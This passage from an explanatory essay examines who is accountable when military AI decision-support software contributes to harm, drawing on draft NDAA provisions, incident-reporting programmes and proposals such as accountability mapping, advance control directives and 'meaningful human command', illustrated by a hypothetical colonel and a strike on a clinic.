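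The draft requires only that systems *enable* "commanders and operators" to exercise "ultimate human responsibility." If a colonel approves a strike and an operator hides a warning about it, this wording does not determine which of them is accountable. A rule requiring one named officer to sign for each target would be narrower and easier to enforce.

The House version of the bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would cover AI across the department, so a faulty supply forecast could count as an incident even if no weapon was fired.

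None of this has become law. The House narrowly passed its bill in July, but CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that the Senate version stalled. Staff began merging the two anyway. In Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expected no floor vote before December. There is therefore no final text that could include Kelly's measure.

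*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) does not list AI among the major unresolved issues. Negotiators may agree about it, or they may just be busy arguing about money and Iran. Incident reporting probably has the best chance of becoming law, because both versions of the bill contain some form of it. But even provisions that nobody opposes could fail with the rest of the bill. The article also reports that the House has tied its version to a disputed law on voter identification.

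Congress can also put pressure on officials by restricting their travel. The previous year's defence law withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave lawmakers unedited video of strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. This year's Senate version would add travel limits for officials who have not met set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). These penalties are small, but they fall on the people withholding the information and don't require anyone to win a court case first.

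The administration is preparing for closer questioning. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to coordinate with it on those requests. Committees investigating Minab could still subpoena Palantir, but the company would have to consider the wishes of the federal government, its largest customer, before answering.

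### Mapping every decision

In the ICRC report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel uses the term "accountability surface" for all the decisions that shaped an outcome. In the colonel's case, these would include her approval, the choice of a summary screen without dates, the purchase of the software, the alert threshold, the staffing of the night shift and the decision not to connect the analyst's notes.

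After a strike, investigators could draw such a map and ask, for each decision, whether a different choice would have saved the clinic and whether the person who made it could have foreseen the danger. The designer who left out the dates would probably appear near the top of the resulting list, although an ordinary inquiry might miss that person.

The main objection is that a map that names 60 people may make nobody answerable. Each can blame the others, and a general who wants to avoid a scandal can call it a failure of the system. Investigators can reduce this danger by ranking the decisions and recommending a response to each important one. They also need contractors' records, which a company may refuse to hand over unless its contract requires it.

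The map would be most useful before anything goes wrong. When a headquarters lists who sets the alert threshold, who can change it and who must be told about the change, it may find that it has assigned nobody to any of these roles.

### Instructions fixed in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), S. Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous systems that act too quickly, or over too long a period, for a person to follow. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander would deliberate in advance and sign instructions for what a system may do.

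The idea could also work for decision support. On Monday the colonel might sign a 72-hour directive with two instructions. The software may not send her any building that nobody has checked in the past 30 days, and it may not lower any battalion's blood stock below 20 units without a call to her. The first instruction would have stopped the strike on the clinic if the system had stored the date of the analyst's check. The second would probably have saved the two wounded soldiers.

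Such a directive names a person and creates a record in a single document. It also uses time better. A commander who would have seven minutes for each of 100 strikes could instead spend a whole day with her lawyers and analysts on one directive that governs all of them.

War produces situations that a commander did not foresee when she signed a directive. If an analyst checks an empty barracks on Sunday and 400 refugees move in on Tuesday, a rule limiting the age of the last check won't protect them, because Sunday's check still counts as recent. Her duty to take precautions continues, so signing the directive on Monday can't discharge it for Wednesday. A mistake in the directive would also affect every decision made under it. An instruction never to strike within 500 metres of a clinic won't protect a clinic that the database lists as a communications post.

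Short expiry dates on directives help keep a commander answerable, and so does requiring a new signature when the fighting changes. But a colonel who has to renew ten directives every morning may soon sign them without reading them.

### Meaningful human command

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. "Meaningful human command", the phrase in Devitt's title, moves the focus to what a commander does before and around each action. The commander sets the purpose and limits, decides who and what should carry out the task, and makes sure they are ready. Commanders have always worked this way with people. A colonel is answerable for sending untrained soldiers into a crowded market, even though she does not aim their rifles.

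Under this approach, an inquiry into the clinic would focus less on the colonel pressing the button and more on whether she had learned how the software fails, given her staff enough time, and told them which doubts to bring to her. The same questions apply to the missing blood, even though she may not have pressed a button in that case.

Critics can fairly object that command is a looser standard than control. A colonel who wrote good orders, ran the training and appointed capable people could claim to have commanded meaningfully even if she approved strikes she knew nothing about. The word "meaningful" does not specify how much she had to know about a target before approving a strike on it.

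The standard can also be unfair to her. She can't retrain her staff on software that changes weekly if nobody tells her what changed, and she can't add analysts whom her superiors have sent elsewhere. An armed force could address both problems by giving her a short list of decisions that she must make herself, such as approving any target whose file is more than 30 days old. It would also have to give her the right to refuse the software until she had the staff and information she needed to make those decisions.
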